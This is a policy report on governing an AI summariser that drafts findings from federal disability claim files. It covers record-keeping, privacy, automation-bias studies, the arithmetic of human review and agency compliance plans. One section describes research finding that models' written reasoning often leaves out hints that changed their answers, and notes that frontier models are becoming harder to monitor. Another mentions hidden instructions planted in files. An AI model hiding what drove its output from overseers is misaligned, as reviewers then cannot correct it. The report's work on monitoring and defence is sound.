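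The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* gives examples of how to apply the exclusion. Agencies may not, for instance, use this schedule to discard an early version with comments that show decision-making if the final record lacks them. In the example about standing, the agency would therefore have to keep the draft with the official's change from "two" to "six" and the reason for it. The agency could probably discard a draft that the official accepted unchanged, and little would be lost if the log noted that nobody had edited it. The retrieved text is harder to classify because it contains no human comments but is the only evidence that the model never received page 305.

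The agency can set a rule for this instead of leaving it to each official's judgement. The National Archives tells agencies to treat material as a record if they determine they need it for legal or business purposes. For example, it says an agency may require staff who handle freedom-of-information requests to save the prompts they used to search for documents, in case they have to defend the search. The agency could do the same for the summariser by declaring the log part of each claim file. It would have good grounds, because the guidance also requires records policies to allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected by the agency's work.

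### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A model's own explanation of why it wrote a sentence is an unreliable record. NIST warns in the Profile that output can include "confabulated logic or citations" that appear to justify a result, and that models sometimes set out logical steps towards an incorrect answer. Officials may trust a false finding more when it comes with such an explanation.

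A language model generates an explanation of its answer in much the same way as the answer itself, by predicting text. It doesn't look up a record of its earlier calculations. The explanation may match those calculations, but its plausibility doesn't prove that it does.

Chen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer, identified cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a hint in a test question differs from evidence in a disability file, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current summariser. But the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving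 out something that changed the answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Changing the evidence is a better test of what the model relied on. In MS-2.9-001, NIST suggests techniques such as counterfactual prompts, which alter the input, and occlusion, which removes part of it. Suppose the summariser reports a lifting limit and cites page 140. The agency could run the file ten times with that page and ten times without it. If the limit appears in all ten drafts with the page and in none without it, the model probably relied on the page. If the limit still appears in nine of the ten drafts without the page, the model is getting it from somewhere else. Another document may repeat the limit, or the model may be predicting it from the diagnosis,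 and the agency would have to check the rest of the file to find out.

These tests take time and require access to the same model version, so an agency can't run them on all 100,000 cases, but it could run them on a sample and on disputed findings. A saved explanation is still a useful guide to which pages to check first.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

The log also creates problems, and the most serious is the risk to privacy. It contains medical details about every claimant, so someone who stole it might learn those details without needing the files. GAO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) called on OMB to address privacy-related gaps in federal AI guidance. NIST suggests that organisations document how provenance data interacts with privacy, and consider anonymising data or removing personal details (MS-2.2-002). That would work for logs collected to study trends, but an appeals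 officer has to know whose case an entry concerns.

For individual cases, it is better to avoid unnecessary copies. The log can store a page's number and fingerprint while the page stays in the protected claim file. The agency can also restrict who may search the log and record each search. Officials have privacy interests too. A log that times every page they open could help an auditor check their reviews, but a manager could use it to punish slow readers. The agency should therefore set limits on the log's use in advance.

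Storage is a weak objection to keeping this system's log. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, a 400-page file contains about 1.2 megabytes of text. Even if the log copied every file in full for 100,000 cases a year, it would add about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Across the whole government, sorting records is likely to cost more than storing them. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reported that government AI use had reached more than 3.4 million users in May, partly through purchasing deals negotiated by the General Services Administration. If each user sent ten prompts a day, agencies would have to classify 34 million prompts daily. The National Archives therefore has a reasonable case for exempting material that employees use only for their own convenience, but the case is much weaker for a system that drafts findings about people's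 benefits.

Trade secrecy mainly affects records about the model. NIST acknowledges the need to protect proprietary information, and in GV-1.2-001 it suggests balancing documentation of training data against the proprietary nature of training methods. The log for a single finding reveals much less about the model, because the source pages, edits and approvals belong to the agency and a version identifier doesn't disclose how the supplier built the model. Prompts need more care, because an attacker who knew the standing instructions could write a more effective hidden command.

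The agency can deal with much of this by giving people different levels of access, which fits NIST's advice to tailor information to a person's role. A claimant could see the cited pages, the model's draft, the official's changes and the name of the approver. An auditor bound by confidentiality could also see the prompts and the supplier's documentation. If a supplier won't tell even that auditor which version of the model produced a draft, the agency should use a different supplier for decisions about benefits.

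## What does human oversight require of people and systems?

The official who signs a finding is the last person who can catch a mistake in the draft before it leads to a wrong decision. NIST and OMB both expect agencies to provide this check. A good log can record that an official opened the cited page and approved the sentence, but not how often officials notice mistakes. Experiments suggest that people miss many of them, so an agency should test its reviewers as well as its model.

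### What NIST asks for

NIST spreads human oversight across all four functions of the AI RMF. Six subcategories matter most for the case-file summariser.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should do | In the case-file summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Define and separate people's roles in using and overseeing AI. | The official decides the claim, while a manager watches error rates across all claims. |
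| Map 2.2 | Document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. | Instructions warn officials that the model reads handwritten notes poorly. |
| Map 3.4 | Define, assess and document processes for making operators proficient. | Officials take a test on drafts that contain known errors. |
| Map 3.5 | Define, assess and document processes for human oversight. | A procedure lists the pages to read before signing, and the agency checks whether it works. |
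| Manage 2.4 | Give named people the means to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use. | The manager can stop the drafts the same day, and officials know how to work without them. |
| Measure 3.3 | Let users and affected people report problems and appeal, and use the results in evaluation. | An appeal that exposes a wrong draft counts in the model's error rate. |

Map 3.5 calls for an agency to define, assess, and document its human oversight. Writing and filing a review procedure defines and documents the oversight, but the agency also needs evidence of what reviewers catch to assess it.

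Appendix C of the AI RMF describes several ways to divide work between people and AI. A system may decide alone, pass a decision to an expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as models that compress video, may need no human oversight. The summariser's draft looks like an additional opinion, but an official who reads it first has no opinion of their own to compare it with.

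NIST warns that combining people and AI can produce more biased decisions than either would make alone, particularly in judgements based on perception. A well-organised combination can also do better than either. NIST does not explain how to achieve this, and it says more study is needed of how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output".

The Profile calls this subject human-AI configuration. NIST warns both that experts may ignore a useful system and that automation bias may develop as systems become more reliable. For example, an official who has checked 300 citations and found them all correct has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

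The Profile suggests testing people's proficiency separately from the model (MP-3.4-004) and tracking the results that people and the system produce together (MP-3.4-005). An agency needs both, because a good combined result may come from an excellent model whose reviewers contribute nothing. The Profile also suggests setting specific criteria for switching a system off (MG-2.4-004), which are easier to agree on before launch than after the office has come to depend on the system's drafts.

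The Profile also goes further than the AI RMF on overrides. Appendix C of the AI RMF says only that data on how often and why people overrule a system "may be useful to collect and analyze", while the Profile includes an action, MS-4.2-004, to monitor and document each override. The Profile offers little on appeals, and none of its five actions under Measure 3.3 describes how to run one.

### What OMB requires

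Four of the seven minimum practices that M-25-21 sets for high-impact AI concern people. OMB requires periodic training and assessment so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage its risks. It also recommends, but does not require, training specific to the system and how the agency uses it. Officials who use the summariser need to practise on disability files, with examples of the model's errors.

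The oversight practice calls for human "oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. It also calls for a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. OMB recognises that human approval is sometimes the wrong safeguard, and gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. A disability decision is not that urgent. A sensible fail-safe for the summariser would withhold the draft and send the whole file to an official whenever the software can't read part of it.

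People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may extend an appeals process it already has, and OMB says the process should not burden the individual unnecessarily. For the summariser, the existing disability appeal would probably be enough, but the appeals officer needs to know that a model drafted the finding. Otherwise the officer may mistake the model's selection of evidence for a colleague's considered judgement.

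The feedback practice covers end users and the public, where appropriate, and agencies must use the feedback in their decisions about the AI. Officials are the end users here, and they will see faults that a survey of claimants could not reveal. A button that lets officials report a bad draft in a few seconds would identify more of these faults than an annual questionnaire.

OMB doesn't require agencies to show that training, fail-safes or appeals reduce errors. An agency could provide all three in full without finding out how many wrong drafts its reviewers approve.

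### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Some early evidence was reassuring, because participants in three experiments in the Netherlands did not defer more to an algorithm than to human experts. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that either an algorithm or human experts had made it. The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 people, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

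In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or from experts. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

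*‘Just like I thought’* reports similar evidence from an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock system for predictive policing. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

These results rule out blind obedience, at least in those settings, but they give less reassurance that reviewers will catch errors. A language model tends to write what is typical, which is also what an experienced official expects. If most claimants with a certain back injury have had a scan, the model may invent one for a claimant who hasn't, and the official may see nothing unusual in it. Reviewers are probably better at catching bizarre errors than plausible ones, and language models are prone to plausible errors.

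A wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did considerably better after wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

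More recently, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reported a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw recommendations without errors, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

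The researchers planted the errors, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. The trial was small and did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so it can't show whether the training helped. But automation bias was still a large problem after 20 hours of training, so an agency should not assume that meeting OMB's training requirement has dealt with it.

How a system presents its answer also affects how much people rely on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation could therefore make an official's review of an answer worse,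 and linking to the relevant page of a source could improve it.

None of these experiments used disability files, and none gives a catch rate that an agency could copy into its plans. Wrong drafts would also be much rarer in the office than wrong recommendations were in the Pakistani trial, which probably makes them harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a file differs from searching a picture, but in both tasks people who rarely find anything may stop looking hard.

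### What review adds at a 2% error rate

Review can also introduce errors, because officials sometimes change a correct draft. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch and put right, and f the share of correct drafts that they wrongly change. The share of findings that end up wrong is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose 2% of the summariser's drafts are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those, and they wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. Of 100,000 drafts, 2,000 start out wrong. Reviewers correct 1,200 and miss 800. They also introduce errors into 980 of the 98,000 correct drafts. After review, 1,780 are wrong, or about 1.8%.

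The review has removed only 220 wrong findings. If each review takes half an hour, the officials have spent 50,000 hours on reviews, or about 227 hours for each wrong finding removed. They also decide the claims in that time, so checking accounts for only part of it. But a claimant who hears that an official checks every draft would probably expect a bigger drop in the error rate than from 2% to 1.8%.

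The value of the same review depends heavily on how good the model is.

| Wrong drafts before review | Errors that reviewers miss | Correct drafts that reviewers spoil | Wrong findings after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 4,000 | 900 | 4,900 (4.9%) |
| 2,000 (2%) | 800 | 980 | 1,780 (1.8%) |
| 1,000 (1%) | 400 | 990 | 1,390 (1.4%) |

Review halves the errors when the model is poor but adds errors when the model is very good. It makes no net difference when the model's error rate, e, equals f/(c + f), about 1.6% here. An agency that upgrades its model and keeps the same review could therefore fall below that rate without noticing.

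*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than this benchmark when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

These figures alone do not justify dropping the review, because the 60% and 1% are assumptions and a real office might do much better or worse. The review may also prevent more harm than the totals indicate, if reviewers catch nearly all the invented medical findings and their own mistakes mostly concern dates. If unaided officials misread 3% of files, an error rate of 1.8% is still a clear improvement, though most of that improvement comes from the model.

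In this example, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would leave 1,380 wrong findings, while halving the rate of wrong changes would leave 1,290. Stopping people from introducing new errors is therefore slightly more useful here than catching more of the machine's errors, which is what agencies tend to think of as oversight.

### Does requiring oversight protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot.

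Green's more serious charge is that such policies make flawed tools look legitimate. If critics show that the summariser often misses evidence of mental illness, the agency can answer that the tool is only an aid and that an official makes every decision. This sounds like a safeguard, so the agency keeps the tool. When a claimant later loses a benefit because of a bad draft, the official who signed it takes the blame, while the managers who bought the system and allowed half an hour for each file may escape it.

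Green therefore wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval through a democratic process.

The assumption that Green criticised persists. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state legislation.

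Green's criticism applies less to M-25-21 than to many policies. OMB does not let an agency escape the high-impact label by adding a human reviewer, and it requires testing and an impact assessment as well as oversight. But the memo does not require evidence that the oversight works, and the public has no vote on whether an agency adopts a system. The criticism applies more directly to an agency that avoids the label by saying that officials read every file when their caseloads make this impossible.

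One answer to Green is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that a person may also be involved to give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, treat the claimant with dignity or slow the process down. An official who catches few errors could still do some of these things well. *Humans in the Loop* also argues that lawmakers often fail to specify which role they intend, and so get a person who is badly placed to perform any of them. In the summariser's case, an official who has half an hour and no knowledge of the file can hardly explain the decision honestly either.

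Another answer is that the poor results come from poor designs. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided, so better design can improve review. This is a good reason to improve oversight, but it doesn't justify trusting an arrangement that nobody has tested. An agency can't know whether its own design is one of the better ones until it measures the results, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

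Public approval is harder to defend as a general rule. It would be slow, and few people would take part if it applied to every minor tool. Old systems and unaided officials also make mistakes, and claimants would remain exposed to them during a long approval process. But publishing the evidence on oversight before launch seems a modest requirement for a system that helps decide 100,000 disability claims a year.

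### Designing a better review

The agency could start by changing what the official sees first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

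The summariser could follow the same principle by showing the official the main medical reports first. The official would write down a provisional view of what the claimant can do before seeing the draft, which would show each sentence beside its source page. If this added ten minutes to every case, it would take about 16,700 hours a year, a ninth of the 150,000 hours the drafts might save.

Source links lead only to pages the draft cites, so they do not show that a draft ignored page 305. The screen should therefore also list the medical documents that the draft does not cite. No experiment described here tested such a list, but it is easy to produce.

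Planting known errors in the drafts officials review has better support. Airport security systems already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced the number of rare targets that people missed. At a 2% error rate, an official who reviews 16 drafts a day sees a wrong one about every three days. With planted errors, officials would see errors more often, and the agency could tell them what they missed.

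They would also replace the assumed 60% with a measurement. If officials catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the Wilson interval puts the true catch rate between about 53% and 67%. The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, or the measured rate will be misleading. The software must also remove them before anyone signs, since it would be indefensible for a claimant to lose a benefit because of a test. To estimate how often officials introduce errors into good drafts, the agency needs a separate set of drafts it knows are correct.

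Recording overrides is useful, but the rate alone is easy to misread. In the example, officials correct 1,200 wrong drafts and spoil 980 correct ones. These 2,180 changes give an override rate of 2.2%, close to the model's 2% error rate. A manager could conclude that officials are catching nearly every error and leaving correct drafts alone, when they are missing 40% of the errors and 45% of their changes are wrong. The agency has to examine samples of both changed and unchanged drafts to learn how many errors officials introduce and how many they miss.

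A second official could check the changes. If that official read each of the 2,180 files in full, reversed three-quarters of the wrong changes and mistakenly reversed 10% of the right ones, the number of wrong findings would fall from 1,780 to 1,165. At two hours a file, this would take about 4,400 hours. The reduction is calculated from guesses about how well the second official would do, so the agency should try the check on a sample first.

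The agency also has to avoid making approval the easy option. If officials must log a written reason for every change but none for an approval, a tired official will learn to approve. Asking for one line in both cases, such as which page settled the claim, would remove that incentive. The evidence on such incentives is thin, and NIST calls for more study of them.

The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's observation that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, but this expert opinion does not establish a safe caseload limit. The summariser's figures are still hard to defend. Half an hour for a 400-page file allows 4.5 seconds a page, and an official working at that speed would sign about 3,600 findings a year. In 2007, the Social Security Administration set a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year for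 the judges who hear disability appeals. Their work takes longer and includes hearings, so that goal is not a suitable benchmark for first decisions. The agency would do better to vary the time allowed in a trial, measure how many planted errors officials catch at each speed, and set the limit from the results.

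## How do agencies turn the requirements into design rules?

A software team can't build suitable human oversight until someone decides which pages an official must read and what the software should do if the official skips them. NIST and OMB leave such decisions to agencies. An agency could make them in the compliance plan that M-25-21 requires it to publish, or in its policy on how staff may use generative AI. But in practice, these documents are more specific about who approves a system than about what the system must do, so the team has to write much of the design on its own.

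### What the plans and policies require

Three documents are detailed enough to compare: the Department of Labor's *Compliance Plan Office of Management and Budget Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), and GSA's directive governing its own use of AI (2025).

| Subject | Department of Labor | OPM | GSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Staff use the department's private AI assistant and avoid giving it personal or sensitive data. | Interim guidance sets out acceptable uses and bans uploading sensitive data to public models. | System owners register each use, and reviewers handle it according to its category. |
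| Review before release | The Chief AI Officer's staff and seven policy offices assess each use. | The AI Governance Board approves each stage of development. | An AI Safety Team reviews each use. |
| Source citation | Staff "validate and verify content". | No rule | No rule |
| Logging | A central store holds the impact assessments. | Systems need "audit logging", but OPM does not list what to log. | The Safety Team records its decisions and reasons. |
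| Human sign-off | The business owner and a representative of the Chief AI Officer sign the assessment. | The board decides whether a system is high-impact and whether it may proceed. | The Safety Team, the Chief AI Officer or the governance board decides, depending on the use. |
| Incident reporting | Staff report accidental exposure of personal data. | No route for users to report problems | Users report security incidents and unregistered uses. |

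GSA replaced its directive in March with a version that reflects a later OMB memo (GSA, 2026). By October, GSA had assigned an "SI Oversight Committee" to sort and score proposed uses.

Most of these rules concern the approval of a system. None requires the log to contain the draft an official read, or requires anyone to sign for an individual output. The rules for staff are also written for a general chatbot. A disability file is almost entirely personal data, so the case-file summariser could not run under Labor's guidelines for its assistant and would need its own approval and rules.

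"Validate and verify content" is sound advice but a poor design rule, because an official could skim a draft and claim to have followed it, and nobody could prove otherwise. NIST's action MS-2.5-003 is more specific because it covers checking sources and citations. Training slides from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) encourage staff to ask whether a tool gives sources. The slides also warn "Allowed ≠ Approved!" to separate two approved tools, VA GPT and Copilot, from others that the network doesn't block.

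The incident rules mostly cover leaks and security breaches, so an official who notices an invented medical finding has no obvious place to report it. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) examined this problem at the Veterans Health Administration, where staff may use the two approved tools with patient information. Clinicians can use the output in medical decisions and copy it into a patient's record. The office found no formal process for reporting, tracking and responding to safety problems with generative AI, and therefore no way to detect patterns. If ten clinicians each correct the same kind of mistake without reporting it, each sees an isolated error and nobody fixes the cause.

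Other departments have written more general policies. The Department of the Interior (2026) makes safe use "every employee's responsibility". The State Department's playbook recommends launching in phases with leadership support, then measuring impact through surveys and focus groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). Surveys can show whether staff find a summariser useful, but they can't reveal errors that staff never noticed.

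### Where plans repeat OMB's words

In 2025, the Department of Commerce and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) each published a *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*. Both plans open with nearly the same sentence, which restates the instruction to publish a plan. Restating the instruction is harmless in an introduction but matters more in the sections that staff must apply.

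OPM's criteria for high-impact systems repeat OMB's list of six protected interests almost word for word. OPM adds no test for whether output is a principal basis for a decision, although it later wrote one for hiring. On waivers, the Department of Labor "intends to follow OMB-specified criteria". The Department of Health and Human Services' *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) commits the department to applying the minimum practices "outlined in M-25-21" and to developing its own waiver procedure later.

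Copying OMB's wording at least keeps an agency's rules consistent with OMB's. OPM described waivers in its own words, and its process differs from the one in OMB's memo M-25-21. At OPM, a programme office asks the AI Governance Board for a waiver and can cite "technical or operational constraints". M-25-21 allows only the Chief AI Officer to grant a waiver, after making a written finding about risk or critical operations. OPM's Chief AI Officer is the board's vice-chair, so the two processes can be reconciled if that officer also makes the written finding, but a team that read only OPM's plan would not know the finding was needed.

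### The path from proposal to retirement

No two agencies follow exactly the same process, but a high-impact system usually passes through eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The team describes the system's purpose, data and users. | At GSA, the system owner registers the use and an executive sponsor backs it. At Labor, each agency within the department reports its uses every quarter. |
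| Risk determination | The agency decides whether the use is high-impact. | At OPM, the board. At Labor, the programme and the Chief AI Officer's staff must agree. |
| Testing | The team tests the system on its intended task. | GSA's Safety Team assesses performance. Labor and OPM name nobody who must sign the test results. |
| Impact assessment | The agency documents benefits, risks and costs, with an independent review. | The official who accepts the risk, under M-25-21. At Labor, the programme and the Chief AI Officer also sign. |
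| Authority to operate | Assessors check the system's security. | The authorising official, a senior manager who accepts the security risk. |
| Release | The system goes into use. | At GSA, the governance board for high-impact uses. At OPM, the AI Governance Board. |
| Monitoring | The agency tracks errors, complaints and changes. | The system owner supplies the evidence at GSA. At Labor, the Chief AI Officer's staff audit it. |
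| Retirement | The agency withdraws access and preserves records. | At OPM, the board. At Labor, the Chief AI Officer's office orders the system's discontinuation if it can't be made compliant. |

The order of the steps varies. For example, testing and the impact assessment overlap because the assessment relies on test results. Agencies also differ in how much they centralise. According to the *Treasury Compliance Plan*, the Treasury's bureaus identify and assess their own uses of AI, and the governance board joins them in overseeing the high-impact ones.

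At the Department of Labor, if a programme and the Chief AI Officer's staff can't agree on a use of AI, it doesn't go ahead until the programme revises its plans. Labor also brings in an outside auditor when the Chief AI Officer's office helped build the system, so that the office doesn't audit its own work.

Labor's plan is less clear about who signs. In different places it names three different pairs: the agency and the Chief AI Officer, the agency's AI coordinator and the officer's representative, and the business owner and that representative. A coordinator who collects forms has much less power over a benefits programme than the person who runs it and can slow the rollout or hire more reviewers.

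Labor's retirement rules give a programme three months to fix a use that an audit finds non-compliant before Labor orders it to stop, but do not specify whether the system keeps running meanwhile. If it does, the summariser would process 25,000 files in that time and, at a 2% error rate, produce 500 wrong drafts. HHS committed to stopping any high-impact tool that missed the deadline for the minimum practices until it complied. A team could avoid the ambiguity by writing down, before launch, which failures stop the system immediately.

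### Authority to operate

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written decision to accept the security risk of running an information system. Agencies granted ATOs long before M-25-21. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, they follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF.

The agency first rates how much harm would follow if someone stole the system's data, altered it or made the system unavailable. The rating can be low, moderate or high. The agency then selects matching safeguards, called controls, from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Once the controls are in place, assessors check them and report the remaining weaknesses to the authorising official, who decides whether the system may run.

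The authorization to operate (ATO) process helps agencies enforce AI rules, because they can refuse to switch on a system that lacks an ATO. OPM requires an ATO before deployment and lets its board suspend the ATO of an AI system that breaks the rules. The board can then revoke access, archive the data and update the inventory. HHS uses the ATO process as one way to keep AI systems in line with the minimum practices.

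But an ATO is weak evidence that a system's findings are correct. Security assessors check whether an outsider could read the summariser's files or tamper with its drafts, so a summariser could pass and still describe a medical scan that never took place. Assessors who are expert in encryption may be poor judges of a disability finding. If an agency combines the two reviews, it should keep the error test as a separate item, signed by someone who knows the benefits programme.

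The Department of Energy's generative AI policy (2025) leaves the department's existing security and procurement processes in force and adds separate requirements. This avoids weakening the older checks but gives teams more checks to pass.

### NIST's control overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST wrote the controls in SP 800-53 for information systems in general. Its COSAiS project adapts them to AI through control overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the project builds on these controls because many organisations already use them and have staff who assess them.

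An annotated outline from NIST (2026) proposes a format in which each entry names a control, the stage of a model's life when it applies and the attack it counters, with advice on applying it to AI. One entry covers least privilege, which means giving people, services and models only the access they need. Under this control, the summariser would have access to only one claimant's file at a time, so a hidden instruction in that file could not make it open anyone else's.

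NIST also proposes to include controls for event logging, input checks, output filtering and fail-safe procedures. They would all be useful for the summariser, but the outline is for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, numbered IR 8605B.

The project is behind its original schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to April–June 2026. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page used a new name for the project, COSIS, but still had only the outline for predictive AI. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

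The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risk across an organisation. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is organised around three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Securing the system matters most to the summariser's builders. The agency's security staff need to deal with AI-enabled attacks whether or not the agency runs a summariser.

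The comment period for that draft closed on 30 January 2026. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for later in the year, and held working sessions in April and May. The status on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the new name, is still "Reviewing Comments".

An agency building a system now can therefore use the existing controls and treat the drafts as advice on security.

### A specification for the case-file summariser

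A good design rule is specific enough for a tester to show when a system breaks it. For example, a tester can show that a system breaks the rule "link every statement about the claimant to a page", but not the rule "minimise confabulation". The specification below turns the guidance into testable rules, and the right-hand column gives the source of each.

| Subject | Rule | Subcategory or minimum practice |
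|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system drafts findings from disability files. It does not recommend granting or denying a claim. | Map 3.3 |
| Access | It reads only the open file and can't send messages or change records. | Measure 2.7 |
| Citations | Every statement about the claimant links to a page. The software flags any statement without a working link. | Measure 2.5 |
| Inference | Labels separate what the file contains from what the model infers, and show who reported each limitation. | Measure 2.9 |
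| Unread pages | If the software can't read a page, it withholds the draft and sends the file to an official. | Measure 2.6; human oversight |
| Omissions | The screen lists every medical document that the draft does not cite. | Map 3.5; human oversight |
| Release test | Graders find a material error in no more than 3 of 300 drafts from randomly chosen files. | Measure 2.3; pre-deployment testing |
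| Training | Officials catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors before they use real drafts. | Map 3.4; training and assessment |
| Review | The draft stays hidden until the official has opened the main medical reports and written a provisional view. | Map 3.5; human oversight |
| Sign-off | The official names the page that settled the claim, whether or not the draft needed changes. | Map 3.5; human oversight |
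| Log | The claim file keeps the source pages, extracted text, prompt, retrieved text, model version, original draft, edits and approver. | Measure 2.8 |
| Monitoring | Graders check 300 random original drafts each month. Eight or more with material errors trigger an investigation. | Measure 2.4; ongoing monitoring |
| Model changes | A new model version must pass the release test before officials use it. | Manage 4.1; AI impact assessment |
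| Incidents | Officials can report a bad draft with one button. A manager examines any invented medical finding the same day. | Manage 4.3; feedback |
| Appeals | The decision letter discloses that a model drafted the findings. The appeals officer reads the file before any AI summary. | Measure 3.3; remedies or appeals |
| Shutdown | A named manager can stop all drafts within an hour, and offices rehearse working without them. | Manage 2.4 |
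| Retirement | The agency keeps logs and test results for as long as anyone can challenge a decision that relied on the system. | Govern 1.7 |

The table includes all seven minimum practices and some rules that go beyond them, such as the disclosure in the decision letter and the list of uncited documents.

Agencies need to make sure the numbers for the release test and the monthly check are consistent. The release test is meant to keep the true error rate below about 3%, so the monthly check should be able to detect a rise to that level. If the true rate is 1%, the check will give a false alarm in about one month in 100. If the rate rises to 3%, it will detect the change in about two months out of three.

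A sensible rule can also create more work than expected. Suppose the scanning software can't read one page in 5,000. With 400 pages in each file, about 7.7% of files contain at least one unreadable page, so the software would withhold about 7,700 drafts a year. If each of those files takes an official two hours instead of half an hour, the rule adds about 11,500 hours of work a year. The team could instead have a clerk rescan the page and withhold the draft only if that fails. It should measure the effect on real files before finalizing the rule.

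Tracing each rule to its source makes the specification easier to maintain. If NIST drops a subcategory or OMB replaces its memo again, the team can find the rules that were based on it and decide whether to keep them. The rule on citations, for example, would be worth keeping even without Measure 2.5.

### Paperwork and delay

The main objection to this process is that it takes too long. If an AI governance board meets every three months and a system needs three approvals to move from experiment to full use, those meetings alone span six months. The summariser might save officials 150,000 hours a year, so they would lose 75,000 hours to a six-month delay. Claimants would also wait longer for decisions.

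Agencies have made versions of this complaint. GAO reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) identified difficulty complying with federal policies and guidance as one of its challenges in using AI. HHS wants to speed up authorizations to operate (ATOs) for AI products and remove "burdensome and unmandated directives". VA's *Building the Future* (2025) describes AI tools for tasks such as summarising documents and helping to process claims as "ready to be used".

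Some forms deserve the criticism, such as an impact assessment that predicts "improved efficiency" without a number. But testing 300 files produces information the agency needs anyway, and if it discovers a serious fault after launch, it could have to reopen thousands of decisions. VA's experience also shows the risk of removing too much. U.S. Medicine reports that a VA AI leader told inspectors the department had interpreted OMB's guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Local staff may well understand a tool's risks best, but they can't see a pattern across hospitals if nobody collects their reports.

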